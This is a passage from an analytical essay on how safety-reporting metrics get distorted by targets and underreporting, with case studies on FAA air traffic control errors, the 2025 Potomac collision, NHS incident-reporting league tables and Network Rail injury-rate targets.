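There is surprisingly little good evidence on this. Marc Edwards's *An Assessment of the Impact of Just Culture on Quality and Safety in US Hospitals* (2018) used a survey of hospitals. Most said they had adopted just culture, yet fear of punishment for mistakes remained common among American hospital staff. Hospitals can easily report adopting a policy, but it may change little on the ward. They also choose whether to adopt just culture, so a survey cannot separate its effect from other differences between hospitals.

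In an online survey of 539 pilots based in Europe, 84% trusted their airline's just culture, compared with 57% in an earlier Australian survey. A third of the European group had at some time failed to report safety information or under-reported it, compared with 53% of the Australians. The legal basis for just culture in European law may help to explain the gap, but differences between the airlines or between the pilots who chose to answer might also explain it. A third is still a large share in a region with some of the strongest protections in the world.

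Bjørn and Grønlykke (2025) interviewed 13 captains at European airlines for a student thesis at Lund. The captains generally approved of just culture, but Bjørn and Grønlykke concluded that it had not reached its full potential for reporting and that pilots needed to understand it better. A study this small can suggest reasons pilots don't report, but not how common those reasons are.

Fear of punishment is only one reason people don't report near misses. Hudson adds embarrassment, loyalty to colleagues, and the belief that nothing will change. He cites a 1990 study of a petrochemical company in which near-miss reports focused on hardware and design, while the company's accidents more often involved organisation and conflicting goals. The interpretation was that workers reported what they thought somebody would fix.

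## Error counts as a performance measure in US air traffic control

The FAA regulates airlines but runs most American air traffic control itself, through a branch called the Air Traffic Organization. Since March 2005 a separate FAA office, the Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service, has supervised that branch much as FAA inspectors supervise an airline. Because both are part of the FAA, the agency was judging its own performance when it counted its controllers' mistakes and set targets for reducing them.

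### What the FAA counted

Until January 2012, the main error count was the number of "operational errors". A controller committed an operational error by letting two aircraft get closer than 90% of the required separation, which near an airport is generally 3 miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Few of these errors harmed anyone, but they are typical precursor events. FAA policy required staff to report suspected errors to a supervisor.

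The facility where the event happened then classified it. The event was an operational error if the controller had caused the loss of separation, a "pilot deviation" if the pilot had, and a "non-event" if the aircraft had stayed far enough apart. The earlier formula for a count of reports therefore needs a fourth factor here, because an event noticed and reported entered the error count only if managers classified it as an error.

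The FAA rated errors from A, the most severe, to C, and set a yearly limit on A and B errors per million operations. The limit was 2.15 in fiscal year 2008, 2.10 in 2009 and 2.05 in 2010, and the FAA exceeded it in all three years. Reducing errors was also one of 30 national targets that helped determine pay rises for more than 80% of FAA employees, and a facility's error count was one criterion for a "Facility of the Year" award.

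The FAA neither rated the severity of pilot deviations in the air nor set a target for them. A manager who blamed the pilot therefore moved an event from a count that the FAA was trying to reduce to one with no target. In *FAA's Process for Reporting and Investigating Operational Errors*, an audit for the Transportation Department's Inspector General, Dobbs (2009) applied the severity scale for controllers' errors to 478 pilot deviations and estimated that a third would have rated A or B.

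### The honour system at Dallas/Fort Worth

The radar facility at Dallas/Fort Worth guides aircraft approaching and leaving one of the world's busiest airports. In 2002 Anne Whiteman, a longtime controller there, complained to official hotlines and described three operational errors. The FAA confirmed two of them but treated them as isolated events. In March 2004 she told the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that protects whistleblowers, that managers were routinely covering up operational errors.

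Mead (2005), the Inspector General at the time, found in *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* that the facility had used an "honor system" for about seven years. When someone suspected an error, a supervisor asked the controllers involved whether they had kept the aircraft apart, and closed the case if they said yes. Radar and radio recordings could have settled the question, but the former manager's written order prohibited anyone from using them until an error had been declared.

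The facility declared 2 operational errors between 1 January and 24 June 2004. The next day a new manager, who had learned of the practice from the investigators, ordered supervisors to check the recordings. By the end of December the facility had confirmed 36 errors, 28 of them of moderate severity. Nothing suggests that the danger in the airspace rose in proportion. Mead's team also replayed 15 recent events that supervisors had dismissed and found that 5 were errors. They could not check older events because the FAA normally kept radar data for only 45 days.

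The former manager's reasons for wanting few errors are less clear. One supervisor recalled him saying that "Region does not want to hear this information" and that his performance ratings depended on the numbers of errors and staff grievances. The supervisor said the manager had also worried that checking recordings would "infuriate the union". The manager gave investigators conflicting accounts, though he admitted destroying a report of a confirmed error. Whiteman mostly blamed a scheme that gave every controller four hours off if the facility went 90 days without an error. Mead thought the scheme was immaterial. The honour system was about five years old when the scheme began in 2002, and controllers earned the time off only once before the FAA abandoned the scheme.

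Mead also compared facilities nationally. In fiscal year 2003 the FAA's 20 high-altitude control centres, which had automatic detection, recorded 684 errors while handling about a quarter of traffic operations. The other 504 facilities, which relied on people to report errors, recorded 501 while handling the rest. The centres therefore recorded about four times as many errors per operation. Their true error rate may differ, because they have to keep aircraft farther apart. But outsiders such as pilots first revealed 22% of the recorded errors at the other facilities, compared with 4% at the centres, which suggests that staff were missing or withholding errors well beyond Dallas.

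### From silence to relabelling

The FAA promised two years of unannounced inspections at Dallas/Fort Worth. The last took place in June 2005. After that, officials in Washington and Boston sampled radar data remotely and had the facility complete a self-assessment, in which its managers reported "100% compliance". In 2007 Whiteman and two others alleged that the cover-up had continued.

*Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (Scovel, 2008), a second report under the same title by Mead's successor, confirmed the alleged cover-up. Managers were now investigating suspected errors, as the FAA had told them to, but they misclassified 62 events between November 2005 and July 2007, blaming pilots for 39 and declaring 23 non-events. Fifteen of the 62 belonged in the two most severe categories.

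The managers had three radar sensors to choose from, and they often picked one that showed enough separation instead of the one the controller had been watching. They also closed cases on the grounds that the controller and pilot had coordinated properly, when the recordings showed that the two had coordinated only after the aircraft were too close. FAA investigators from the regional office told the managers that some of the supposed pilot deviations were obvious controller errors, but the managers ignored the advice.

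Scovel held seven managers responsible. Two of them were quality assurance managers, whose job was to check the classifications, but the facility's top managers wrote their performance reviews. Over four and a half months in 2007, 8 of the 32 events that the facility classified as pilot deviations (25%) should have been classified as controllers' errors, compared with about 3% at similar facilities. That is a small number of events, but Scovel had other evidence of intent, including two managers who said they saw it as their job to find a way to avoid blaming the controller.

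The airlines' protected reporting programme unintentionally helped to hide the errors. When the facility blamed a pilot whose airline took part in the programme, FAA inspectors assumed the facility was right and passed the case to the programme's committee. If the committee decided the pilot had done nothing wrong, the case ended and nobody asked the facility who had caused the loss of separation. At least three pilots at other airlines received letters of warning or correction over events that the facility had misclassified.

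The case is good evidence that managers can lower an error count when they control how errors are classified, but weaker evidence that the targets made them do it. Scovel could not establish a motive and found no sign that senior FAA leaders knew of the misclassification or had encouraged it. AVweb's *…Problems Solved?…* had reported in 2005 that controllers and managers got bonuses if the safety statistics improved, but Scovel found no evidence that performance pay contributed, since one facility among more than 125 could hardly affect a national target. The local incentives were more direct. In August 2007, during the investigation, the FAA named Dallas/Fort Worth its regional facility of the year, partly because of the false count.

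Dobbs's auditors examined 372 pilot deviations and non-events from other facilities and found 3 that should have been classified as operational errors. The Dallas managers were therefore unusual, and targets alone do not seem to be enough to corrupt a count, although Goodhart's law might suggest they are. But the auditors could mostly examine only events that somebody had already recorded, so they learned little about errors that controllers at other airports never mentioned.

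The FAA removed the facility's manager and assistant manager in 2008 and admitted that it had not kept its earlier promises, as Flight International reported. Whiteman filed a claim against the agency that November. According to Insurance Journal's *Texas Air Traffic Controller Files Claim Against FAA* (2008), her lawyer said she had turned down a settlement of less than $50,000, and the FAA denied that it retaliates against people who raise concerns. Her colleagues could see that she had been right twice and was still in dispute with her employer four years after her first disclosure.

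### Protected reports, automatic detection and a new score

The FAA then began learning about errors through its Air Traffic Safety Action Program, which is modelled on the airlines' programme. It gives controllers who report their own mistakes similar protection, and a similar committee decides which reports qualify. The programme covered every facility by October 2010 and had collected more than 58,000 reports by the end of 2012.

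The FAA also installed software at airport facilities that uses radar data to flag possible losses of separation. High-altitude centres had used such software for years. In January 2012 the FAA stopped using the term "operational error" and moved investigations from the facilities to three regional offices. As a result, the managers whom the count reflected on no longer chose how to label events.

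The error count rose sharply during these changes:

| Fiscal year | Operational errors | Category A errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 1,338 | – |
| 2007 | 1,391 | – |
| 2008 | 1,349 | – |
| 2009 | 1,234 | 37 |
| 2010 | 1,887 | 43 |
| 2011 | 1,895 | 55 |

The FAA attributed most of the 53% jump in recorded errors in 2010 to better reporting. Guzzetti (2013), in *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation*, another audit for the Inspector General, disagreed in part. Errors at the high-altitude centres had risen by 39%, from 353 to 489, even though those centres already detected errors automatically, which suggested a real increase. Another 147 of the additional errors were landings in southern California that had been legal under a waiver. The oversight office revoked the waiver as unsafe and reclassified the landings as errors.

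These two items account for 283 of the 653 additional errors. The other 370 came from airport facilities, and Guzzetti did not say how many reflected more reporting and how many reflected more danger. If actual errors at those facilities had grown by the same 39%, they would have risen from 881 to about 1,220, close to the 1,251 recorded without the reclassified landings. Better reporting would explain almost none of the rise. But there is no particular reason to think that errors near airports grew at the same rate as errors at high altitude, and Guzzetti also mentioned better replay tools and stricter rules on checking pilots' readbacks. Two months later, Guzzetti told a Senate committee in *FAA's Progress and Challenges in Advancing Safety Oversight Initiatives* (2013) that the reason for the increases was unknown.

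Dallas/Fort Worth recorded 84 errors in fiscal year 2009, the highest count among the ten facilities where errors increased most the following year. Southern California had 33 and central Florida 5. Ranking the ten by error count would have rated Dallas/Fort Worth worst, although investigators had just forced it to count its errors honestly.

From 2011 the FAA used a different score, the number of high-risk losses of separation per 1,000 losses of all kinds. Its goal was 20 or fewer, and the first year's result was 24.5. This score gives controllers an incentive to report more minor losses, because doing so improves it. If 20 of 1,000 losses are high-risk and controllers start reporting twice as many minor ones, the score falls from 20 to about 10 although flying is no safer. Something like this may have happened in 2013. Newsday's *U.S. airplane near collisions jumped in 2013, FAA reports*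 reported that recorded losses of separation almost doubled while high-risk ones fell from 41 to 38, which would roughly halve the score. Rewarding candid reporting is much better for learning than penalising it, but neither kind of score measures danger.

The new system still depended on what officials chose to examine and how they classified it. The FAA investigated only automatic alerts in which aircraft had kept less than 70% of the required separation. It had 16 people in the regional offices for this work, and expected a full review to add 600 to 900 cases a day. The count for 2011 looks flat partly because senior officials decided that 157 take-offs and landings near a disabled aircraft at Charlotte had not been runway incursions after all. If they had counted these, the total would have risen by about 9%.

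About half the events that controllers described in protected reports were missing from the FAA's official database, so facility managers apparently did not know about them. Guzzetti wanted the FAA to add any losses of separation among them to its official count. The FAA said that this raised legal problems and that automatic detection already caught the vast majority. Guzzetti doubted that, since nobody had compared the two sets of records. He was right to question whether the count was complete, but his proposal would also have made confidential admissions part of a published performance figure, which might have discouraged controllers from making them.

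### The collision near Washington in January 2025

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River as the jet approached Reagan National airport, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was on Route 4, a published path that ran along the river beneath the approach to runway 33. A helicopter flying over the eastern bank at the route's maximum permitted altitude of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below a landing airliner.

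The FAA already had the data to count how often aircraft came close to each other there. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times. In 85 of those cases they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. In March 2025 FlightGlobal quoted Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chair, as saying that the data came from "a voluntary safety reporting system that FAA could have used any time". But *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the NTSB's final report, makes clear that the counts came from radar. An FAA programme that pools safety data from airlines and the agency itself had access to them.

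People had reported the danger too. Over nearly five years, airline pilots filed 85 reports about close calls with helicopters near the airport through their companies' protected programmes. Controllers filed 26 through their own protected programme over more than twelve years, and 90 mandatory reports over eleven years. NASA's public database had 33 accounts going back to 1988. In one from April 2024, an airline pilot described passing about 300 feet above a helicopter that nobody had warned him about. He was landing on a different runway, but his suggestion for DCA (the airport's code) applied to both: "Need to have better separation for DCA traffic".

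Military flights made up 79% of helicopter traffic on the routes near the airport, but the Army's near-miss system contained no reports from the area. FAA tracking data showed that about half the flights on the relevant stretch of Route 4 had exceeded the altitude limit at least once. A measure that rated helicopter operators higher for filing fewer near-miss reports would have given the Army the best possible score.

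A standard safety indicator was misleading as well. Airliners carry a system that orders the pilots to climb or descend if a collision seems imminent. Near Reagan National it gave 13.9 such orders per 10,000 flights, well below the national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. But to avoid false alarms, the system does not give these orders below 900 feet during descent, and the helicopters were crossing the approach path below that height. About half the airliners using the airport did not record the milder warnings that the system gives lower down. The FAA's own monitoring had not identified the airport as unusually risky, partly because it did not look at helicopters separately from other traffic.

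### Why nobody acted on the data

The NTSB found that the FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter and did not routinely combine its radar data on them. A process that might have done so, by looking for patterns across many encounters, began in 2022, but the FAA suspended it for revision after three months. The agency also had no formal way to tell helicopter operators that they had set off an airliner's collision alert. The Army took no part in the programme through which airlines and controllers compared their reports, so reports from the two sides of an event were often not brought together. FAA rules required a yearly review of helicopter routes, but the agency could produce no record of any being done.

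This criticism relies partly on hindsight. The 15,214 encounters were 1.6% of about 944,000 airline operations, and radar data do not show whether a pilot had agreed to keep the other aircraft in sight, which would have made an encounter legal. An analyst in 2023 would have had thousands of other patterns to examine at hundreds of airports. But the encounters were concentrated in a few places, including the site of the collision, and a map would have shown this. Even if most were legal, that would not have been reassuring, because the NTSB listed overreliance on pilots keeping each other in sight among the causes of the accident, along with the route's position and the FAA's failure to review the data.

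A former quality control specialist, who worked at the tower from 2018 to early 2022, told the NTSB that losses of separation were common but mostly went unreported, and that managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility "look bad". She said she had suffered retaliation for raising safety problems. The tower's operations manager called its safety culture "robust". The specialist's account is one person's, given after she retired, but the NTSB reached similar conclusions. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the board, the leader of its safety data group listed fear of retaliation among the findings and said that the Air Traffic Organization's management had not fostered a positive safety culture (Price, 2026).

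Her story resembles the one from Dallas, although by then controllers had a protected programme and software monitored for losses of separation. She did not mention a bonus or a numerical target. Managers may want a low count simply because others will judge them by it.

The NTSB has asked the FAA to define standard measures of how close aircraft come, and to tell everyone involved promptly after a close encounter. It also wants an independent panel to examine the safety culture of the Air Traffic Organization, and the Inspector General to audit how the organization shares data. These steps would help people notice patterns, but failure to notice was only part of the problem at Reagan National. According to Price, the FAA had not adopted changes that a group of helicopter operators and tower staff had proposed to make Route 4 safer. The FAA removed the stretch of the route beside the airport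 from its charts on 14 March 2025, six weeks after the collision.

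## Hospitals in England scored on how much they report

Most of the scores described so far treat a low count of errors or near misses as good. Officials in England's National Health Service (NHS), however, have tended to take a large number of reports, particularly of events that harmed nobody, as a sign that staff feel free to speak up, because they know that hospital staff report only a fraction of the mishaps they see.

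Rewarding high totals removes the reason to suppress reports, but it can penalise improvement. When the airline in the earlier example became safer, its reports fell from 60 to 24, so a regulator using this rule would have lowered its score. If its near misses had doubled instead and its staff had kept reporting at the same rate, it would have filed 120 reports and scored better.

### How the NHS collected and read the reports

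The National Patient Safety Agency set up the National Reporting and Learning System in 2003. When staff noticed an incident that had harmed a patient or could have, they recorded where it happened, how much harm it did and what went wrong. Most entered this in their hospital's computer system, and the hospital uploaded the reports in batches. The agency looked for recurring dangers and sent out national warnings. The law did not require staff to report most near misses.

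According to Howell, Burns and colleagues' *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (2015), the Care Quality Commission, which inspects English hospitals, was already assessing how many incidents each hospital reported. A major inquiry into failings in hospital care had expressed some disbelief that hospitals were not routinely compared in this way.

NHS England, which later took over the system, told users to treat the figures as a measure of reporting culture, not of how many incidents occurred. By that measure, the best hospital has many reports but few of serious harm, because its staff evidently report small problems too. But a hospital where many small things go wrong would produce the same figures. NHS England also conceded that a hospital with few reports might have few incidents.

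The health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, asked the UK Statistics Authority, the country's statistics watchdog, to assess the figures. Its *Assessment of compliance with the Code of Practice for Official Statistics* (2015) refused them the status of National Statistics, the watchdog's mark of quality. The watchdog concluded that NHS England did not know how complete or accurate the data were, which made it difficult to compare hospitals with confidence. It also warned that people might make bad decisions based on the data.

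### The league table of 2016

Nine months later, on 9 March 2016, Hunt's department published a ranking based partly on the same data. The Department of Health's *Learning from mistakes league* (2016) covered 230 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other health services, and combined reporting data with the 2015 NHS staff survey. It scored trusts on how fair and effective their reporting procedures were, how secure staff felt about reporting unsafe care, and how many staff felt able to contribute to improvements. Northamptonshire Healthcare NHS Foundation Trust's *NHFT in top quarter of NHS trusts for openness and transparency* adds that reports of bullying and harassment counted too.

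| Category | Trusts |
|---|---|
| Outstanding levels of openness and transparency | 18 |
| Good levels | 102 |
| Significant concerns | 78 |
| Poor reporting culture | 32 |

Hunt presented the league table as a move away from punishment. BBC News' *NHS trusts ranked on learning from mistakes* quotes him as wanting the health service to "unshackle" itself from "a quick-fix blame culture". The trusts at the bottom still got blamed. The Lincolnite's *League table ranks Lincolnshire's hospital trust as "poor" in learning from mistakes* (2016) told local readers that their trust had come 220th.

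The headline, like the league's name, also confused reporting with learning. Pascoe and McIntosh (2016), in *Learning from mistakes*, welcomed the league as a first step but objected that it did not measure learning. A trust could score well because its staff reported freely and felt involved, even if it never fixed what they reported. Pascoe and McIntosh expected the league to act as a set of targets by proxy, so that reporting would rise but learning would not improve. They also thought that trusts competing for rank would be less willing to share lessons with each other. Both were predictions made within weeks of the league's publication. The score was harder to inflate than a bare count of reports, though, because a trust can't change its staff's survey answers just by filing more forms.

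*Learning and transparency must remain focus in new healthcare league tables* (2016), by NHS Providers, the body that represents trusts, described the league as the first of an annual series, but the department's page for the league lists no second edition. That December, NHS Improvement, the regulator that had been due to publish the league, issued its *National Reporting and Learning System data principles* (2016). It warned everyone who used the reporting data, including its own staff, that the data "do not tell us if an organisation is safe or unsafe" and that presenting them badly could discourage reporting. The same document still listed reporting culture first among the things the data reflect, so NHS Improvement had not rejected the idea behind the league.

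### Whether hospitals that report more are safer

Howell and colleagues had published the most direct test of this three months before the league appeared. They obtained nearly 5.9 million reports from 148 general hospital trusts, covering January 2003 to May 2013. About 70% described incidents that did no harm, and 0.9% described severe harm or death.

To compare trusts, Howell and colleagues took the 399,751 reports from 2011 and divided each trust's total by its admissions. The NHS calls this a "reporting rate", but it does not measure the share of detected events that staff report. The median trust filed 5.87 reports per 100 admissions. The researchers expected trusts that reported more to have fewer deaths than their mix of patients would predict, more satisfied patients, and fewer negligence claims.

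They found none of this. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one, the correlation between reports and deaths was −0.01. They could not distinguish the correlations with patients' ratings (0.09) or claims per bed (−0.15) from chance. The paper's abstract states that hospitals with more reports had significantly fewer claims, but the results in its tables don't support that.

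Reports of actual harm followed a different pattern from total reports. Trusts with more clinicians per bed reported less harm, which Howell and colleagues suggested might reflect safer care. Trusts facing more claims reported more harm, and they suggested that staff might be documenting harm when they expected a claim. They thought reported harm deserved further study as an indicator, but concluded that nobody should use overall reporting figures to assess a hospital's safety.

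The staff survey somewhat supports the idea that the figures reflect culture. Trusts filed more reports where staff said their employer encouraged reporting (a correlation of 0.26), told them about incidents (0.23) and explained what had changed as a result (0.20). They filed fewer where staff said the trust punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). The number of reports was not clearly related to whether staff had seen an incident in the past month. But even the strongest of these correlations accounts for only about 7% of the variation in trusts' rankings, so a trust's position is a poor guide to how open it is.

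The lack of a link between reporting and deaths is not conclusive either. Howell and colleagues acknowledged that the death measure is only weakly related to avoidable deaths, so it might miss a real difference in safety. Two effects could also cancel out if dangerous hospitals have more to report, while open hospitals report more and become safer. A regulator who saw only a hospital's total number of reports could not tell whether the hospital was dangerous or open.

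When most incidents go unreported, small differences in staff's willingness to report can easily outweigh differences in safety. Howell and colleagues cite a review of patients' notes at one NHS hospital, which found that the national reporting system had captured only about 5% of the incidents that harmed patients. If a hospital with that reporting rate persuades its staff to report 10%, its count doubles even though its patients are no worse off.

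### Hospitals that look harder find more

Differences in detection can distort a count even when nobody decides whether to report. *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) examined blood clots after surgery in the United States. Public rankings already used hospitals' clot rates, and payment schemes were about to use them. Some clots are found only if a doctor orders a scan, so a hospital that scans more patients may find more clots and look worse, which is called surveillance bias.

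They analysed insurance claims for 954,926 patients discharged from 2,786 hospitals after 11 types of major operation, and divided the hospitals into four groups by how often they scanned. The group that scanned least did 32 scans per 1,000 patients and had 5.0 clots per 1,000, after adjustment for the patients' risks. The group that scanned most did 167 scans and had 13.5 clots per 1,000.

The second group, which scanned more, found roughly 8 clots per 100 scans, compared with about 16 in the group that scanned least. This suggests that its doctors were scanning people with weaker signs of a clot, rather than treating patients who had more clots. Bilimoria and colleagues also scored hospitals on features associated with quality, such as accreditations. The highest-scoring quarter gave recommended preventive treatment slightly more often than the lowest (95.5% against 93.3%) but recorded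 more clots (6.4 per 1,000 against 4.8). A patient who chose a hospital for its low clot rate might well have chosen one that looked for clots less often.

The FAA's automatic detection reduced this problem by applying the same test to all radar tracks. Hospitals have no equivalent for most incidents. Rewarding high counts would stop penalising the hospitals that look hardest, but it would also reward a hospital whose patients actually had more clots.

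### Padding the count

When high report counts are rewarded, hospitals can cheat by filing trivial reports, instead of suppressing reports as they could if low counts were rewarded. Trivial reports are easy to file because the NHS definition of an incident includes anything unintended that could have led to harm.

A trust might file 600 reports a month, 180 of which involve harm. If its managers then asked every ward to log mislaid notes and late medicine rounds, the wards might file another 300 reports, all true and none involving harm. The trust would now have 900 reports, and the share involving harm would have fallen from 30% to 20%. It would look more open on both measures, although staff would be no more willing to admit serious mistakes.

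In *The problem with incident reporting*, the safety researcher Macrae (2015) described a version of this problem that involved no cheating. He noted that patients' falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in the national system. He argued that hospitals could count common falls better in other ways and keep incident reports for serious or surprising events. Airline safety investigators, by contrast, worry about receiving too many reports and missing the important ones.

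Macrae's larger complaint was that counting reports had displaced investigating them. "We collect too much and do too little," he wrote. Health care borrowed incident reporting from aviation, where it had grown out of decades of systematic investigation. Hospitals copied the forms and databases but had no comparable tradition of investigating reports. Macrae compared the result to the 47 four-drawer filing cabinets of past investigations that British Airways had in 1989, most of which were only of historical interest.

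Macrae sees a report as a prompt to investigate. If a nurse reports that a patient received someone else's medicine, the hospital knows enough to start an investigation, and a longer form would mostly gather details that later prove wrong. He also doesn't mind that reports are a biased sample. When a safety team draws attention to a hazard, staff notice and report it more often, which makes the trend in reports unreliable but tells the team more about the hazard. A score based on volume would reward repeated reports of the same event, but to Macrae they suggest that people are reporting well without learning enough from the reports.

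In a reply titled *Opportunities for incident reporting*, researchers who had analysed more than 50,000 written accounts from general practice and other primary care defended the databases as a source of learning. But they agreed with Macrae that simply aiming for more reports was a mistake.

Macrae would still hold managers to account, but for what they improved after incidents rather than for how many they had. This is harder to score because somebody has to judge whether an improvement was real. He also wanted an independent national body to investigate the most serious cases, and had advised the parliamentary inquiry that recommended one. The government accepted the recommendation and expected to have the body in place by April 2016.

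### Two tracks for two purposes in the United States

Another answer is to stop using the same reports for both learning and judging performance. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000), the report that made medical error a national issue in the United States, described accountability and learning as compatible in principle but "difficult to satisfy simultaneously". It proposed running a separate system for each.

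Under the first system, hospitals would have to report deaths and serious injuries from medical care to state governments. The states would investigate and make the results public. The Institute chose these events because they are easy to identify and hard to conceal, so the count would depend less on hospitals' willingness to report. The second system would take voluntary, confidential reports of near misses and minor harm, and the law would prevent plaintiffs' lawyers from obtaining them.

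Some members of the Institute of Medicine's committee had wanted to keep all the information confidential because fear of lawsuits stops people from disclosing errors, while others thought the public had a right to know. The two tracks gave each side part of what it wanted. The Institute added that filing a mandatory report should not by itself make anything public, because only an investigation can establish whether an error caused the harm.

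Reporting was incomplete even on the mandatory track. Colorado's existing programme received 17 reports in its first two years and more than 1,000 ten years later, while New York's received about 20,000 a year. Differences in population and rules may explain some of that gap, but the Institute believed that every state programme had a problem with underreporting. A legal duty to report makes counts more comparable only if someone checks compliance.

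The mandatory track drew opposition from people who ran voluntary systems and from hospitals. Cohen (2000), in *Why error reporting systems should be voluntary*, argued that voluntary systems provide better information for reducing errors. He was president of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, which promotes reporting without punishment. A hospital risk manager quoted in Relias Media's *Mandatory reporting proposal is scaring risk managers* said that accountability "sounds an awful lot like blame". Their objection is weaker against a system limited to deaths and serious injuries, which victims and their families may pursue anyway.

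In 2005 Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act, which gives a federal privilege to safety information that hospitals voluntarily report to a patient safety organisation, a body that collects such information and looks for lessons in it. Relias Media's *Patient safety legislation removes reporting barriers* quotes a health-care lawyer who called this a significant step, because fear of reprisals and lawsuits had held some organisations back.

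Courts have had to decide whether the federal privilege for voluntary safety reports also covers records that state law requires. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), a family suing a hospital asked for its reports of adverse incidents, which Florida's constitution entitles patients to see. The hospital argued that some of them were privileged because it had placed them in its system for reporting to a patient safety organisation. The Florida Supreme Court ruled for the family, holding that the privilege did not cover records that state law required the hospital to create or keep. A hospital therefore cannot make a mandatory report secret by also filing it as a voluntary one. But a nurse writing an account may not know whether a court will later treat it as privileged.

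The division also depends on how hospitals grade harm. If reports of serious harm become public and reports of minor harm stay confidential, managers have a reason to grade a borderline injury as minor, much as managers at Dallas/Fort Worth relabelled controllers' errors.

### What England tells users of its data now

England has since replaced its reporting system with the Learn from Patient Safety Events service, which began in July 2021. The old system closed on 30 June 2024. Staff, patients and the public can use the new service, which also accepts examples of good care. Recording remains largely voluntary.

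The change showed how far counts depend on the system that collects them. NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report* (2026) compares the average month under the old system, from January 2021 to September 2023, with the average month under the new one, from July to December 2024:

| Physical harm | Old system | New system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144,163 | 149,026 | +3% |
| Low | 52,780 | 68,544 | +30% |
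| Moderate | 6,160 | 11,660 | +89% |
| Severe | 642 | 1,199 | +87% |
| Fatal | 558 | 1,273 | +128% |

NHS England thinks it unlikely that harm really increased this much. Hospitals used to check the degree of harm before uploading reports, but the new service receives reports immediately, and staff may fill in unfamiliar forms less accurately. Staff may also be giving less priority to recording minor events. NHS England left open whether that was partly due to its Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, which lets trusts concentrate their investigations where they expect to learn most.

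A change of definition probably explains some of the rise in deaths. The old system counted a death if it was directly attributable to the incident. According to NHS England's *Learn from patient safety events service data principles* (2021), staff using the new service should select "fatal" if there is even a slight possibility that the incident contributed. The share of incidents without harm fell from 71% to 64%, so anyone who takes many reports with little harm as a sign of openness would conclude that the NHS had become less open.

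The instructions to users have barely changed since 2016. They still say that the data reflect recording culture, do not show whether an organisation is safe, and could discourage recording if presented badly. NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026), which covers January to March 2026, warns against reading a low rate as safe or a high one as unsafe. It then gives the rates for individual trusts in a file that anyone can download and sort into a league table. Among general hospital trusts, the rates ranged from 9 to 124 incidents per 1,000 days that patients spent in a bed.

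The government has also returned to ranking trusts, and in 2025 it began publishing quarterly tables of their overall performance. Lawes reported in *Best and worst hospitals revealed in landmark league table* that Wes Streeting, the health secretary at the time, said the tables would show where trusts urgently needed support. NHS England's principles would rule out using incident counts in such tables to measure safety. They are less clear about using the counts to measure openness, as the 2016 league did.

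## Railway contractors in Britain paid and ranked on low injury counts

A railway contractor with a bad safety score could lose its next contract, whereas an NHS trust near the bottom of a league table is still the local hospital. The contractor is therefore in a position closer to that of private AI regulators competing for work. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, began setting targets for injury rates in 2004. Over the next five years, its staff and contractors apparently failed to report hundreds of injuries that the law required them to report.

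### The legal duty and the rate built on it

The Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations 1995 (RIDDOR) required railway employers to report certain accidents to the Office of Rail Regulation. Major injuries included amputations and most fractures. A lost-time injury was a less serious one that kept someone from doing their full normal duties for more than three consecutive days, including weekends and holidays. A track worker who sprained a wrist and answered telephones for the next week therefore had a reportable injury, even without missing a shift.

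Network Rail turned these mandatory reports into an accident frequency rate:

accident frequency rate = (deaths + major injuries + lost-time injuries in 12 months) ÷ hours worked × 100,000

Network Rail chose the injury rate because a legal duty to report injuries should have made the data consistent across companies. The rate counts a death and a sprain equally, so in 2008 Network Rail added a second measure that counted 200 lost-time injuries as equal to one death.

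The Rail Safety and Standards Board's *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011) describes how Network Rail considered contractors' accident rates when assessing firms for work, and set a target rate for each main contractor that worked more than a million hours a year. Such targets left little room for bad luck. At the 2010/11 national target of 0.150 accidents per 100,000 hours, a firm working a million hours a year could report one accident in that year but not two.

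In 2006 Network Rail suspended the contractor Carillion from bidding for new work because of safety concerns that included its accident rate. Some people in the industry believed that Network Rail had punished Carillion partly for reporting honestly. Four track-renewal companies shared a pool of up to £1 million a year according to their scores. The accident rate made up only 6% of the score, but RSSB thought it could move a company down one place, which could cost the company up to £100,000.

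From October 2007 Network Rail also ranked its own 40 local maintenance units, using a league table based on more than injury counts. If a train nearly hit track workers, their unit gained 100 points for reporting it but lost 50 if only the driver reported it. A unit also lost 50 points for a lost-time injury, but in 2008/09 it could gain up to 80 by investigating the accident well.

The larger penalty came from a separate scheme that gave teams certificates, fleeces and mugs for going 365 days without a reportable accident. The certificates also earned league points, so by 2009/10 an average unit could lose 4,300 points over a single injury. Managers' safety tours still contributed far more to most scores, but front-line staff told RSSB they thought reported accidents mattered most. The managers of the bottom ten units had to explain themselves to the maintenance director.

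### How the missing injuries came to light

A broken leg is hard to hide, but a sprain is much easier. If people conceal injuries, the number of lost-time injuries should therefore fall faster than the number of major ones. In April 2010 the regulator told Network Rail that it was worried about the ratio between them, which was then about one to one. RSSB's figures for the two main parts of the business, which include some injuries that Network Rail added or reclassified later, show what had happened:

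| Lost-time injuries per major injury | Maintenance, mostly Network Rail staff | Projects, mostly contractors |
|---|---|---|
| 2005/06 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 2006/07 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 2007/08 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 2008/09 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 2009/10 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Part of 2010/11, after new instructions | 2.9 | 2.5 |

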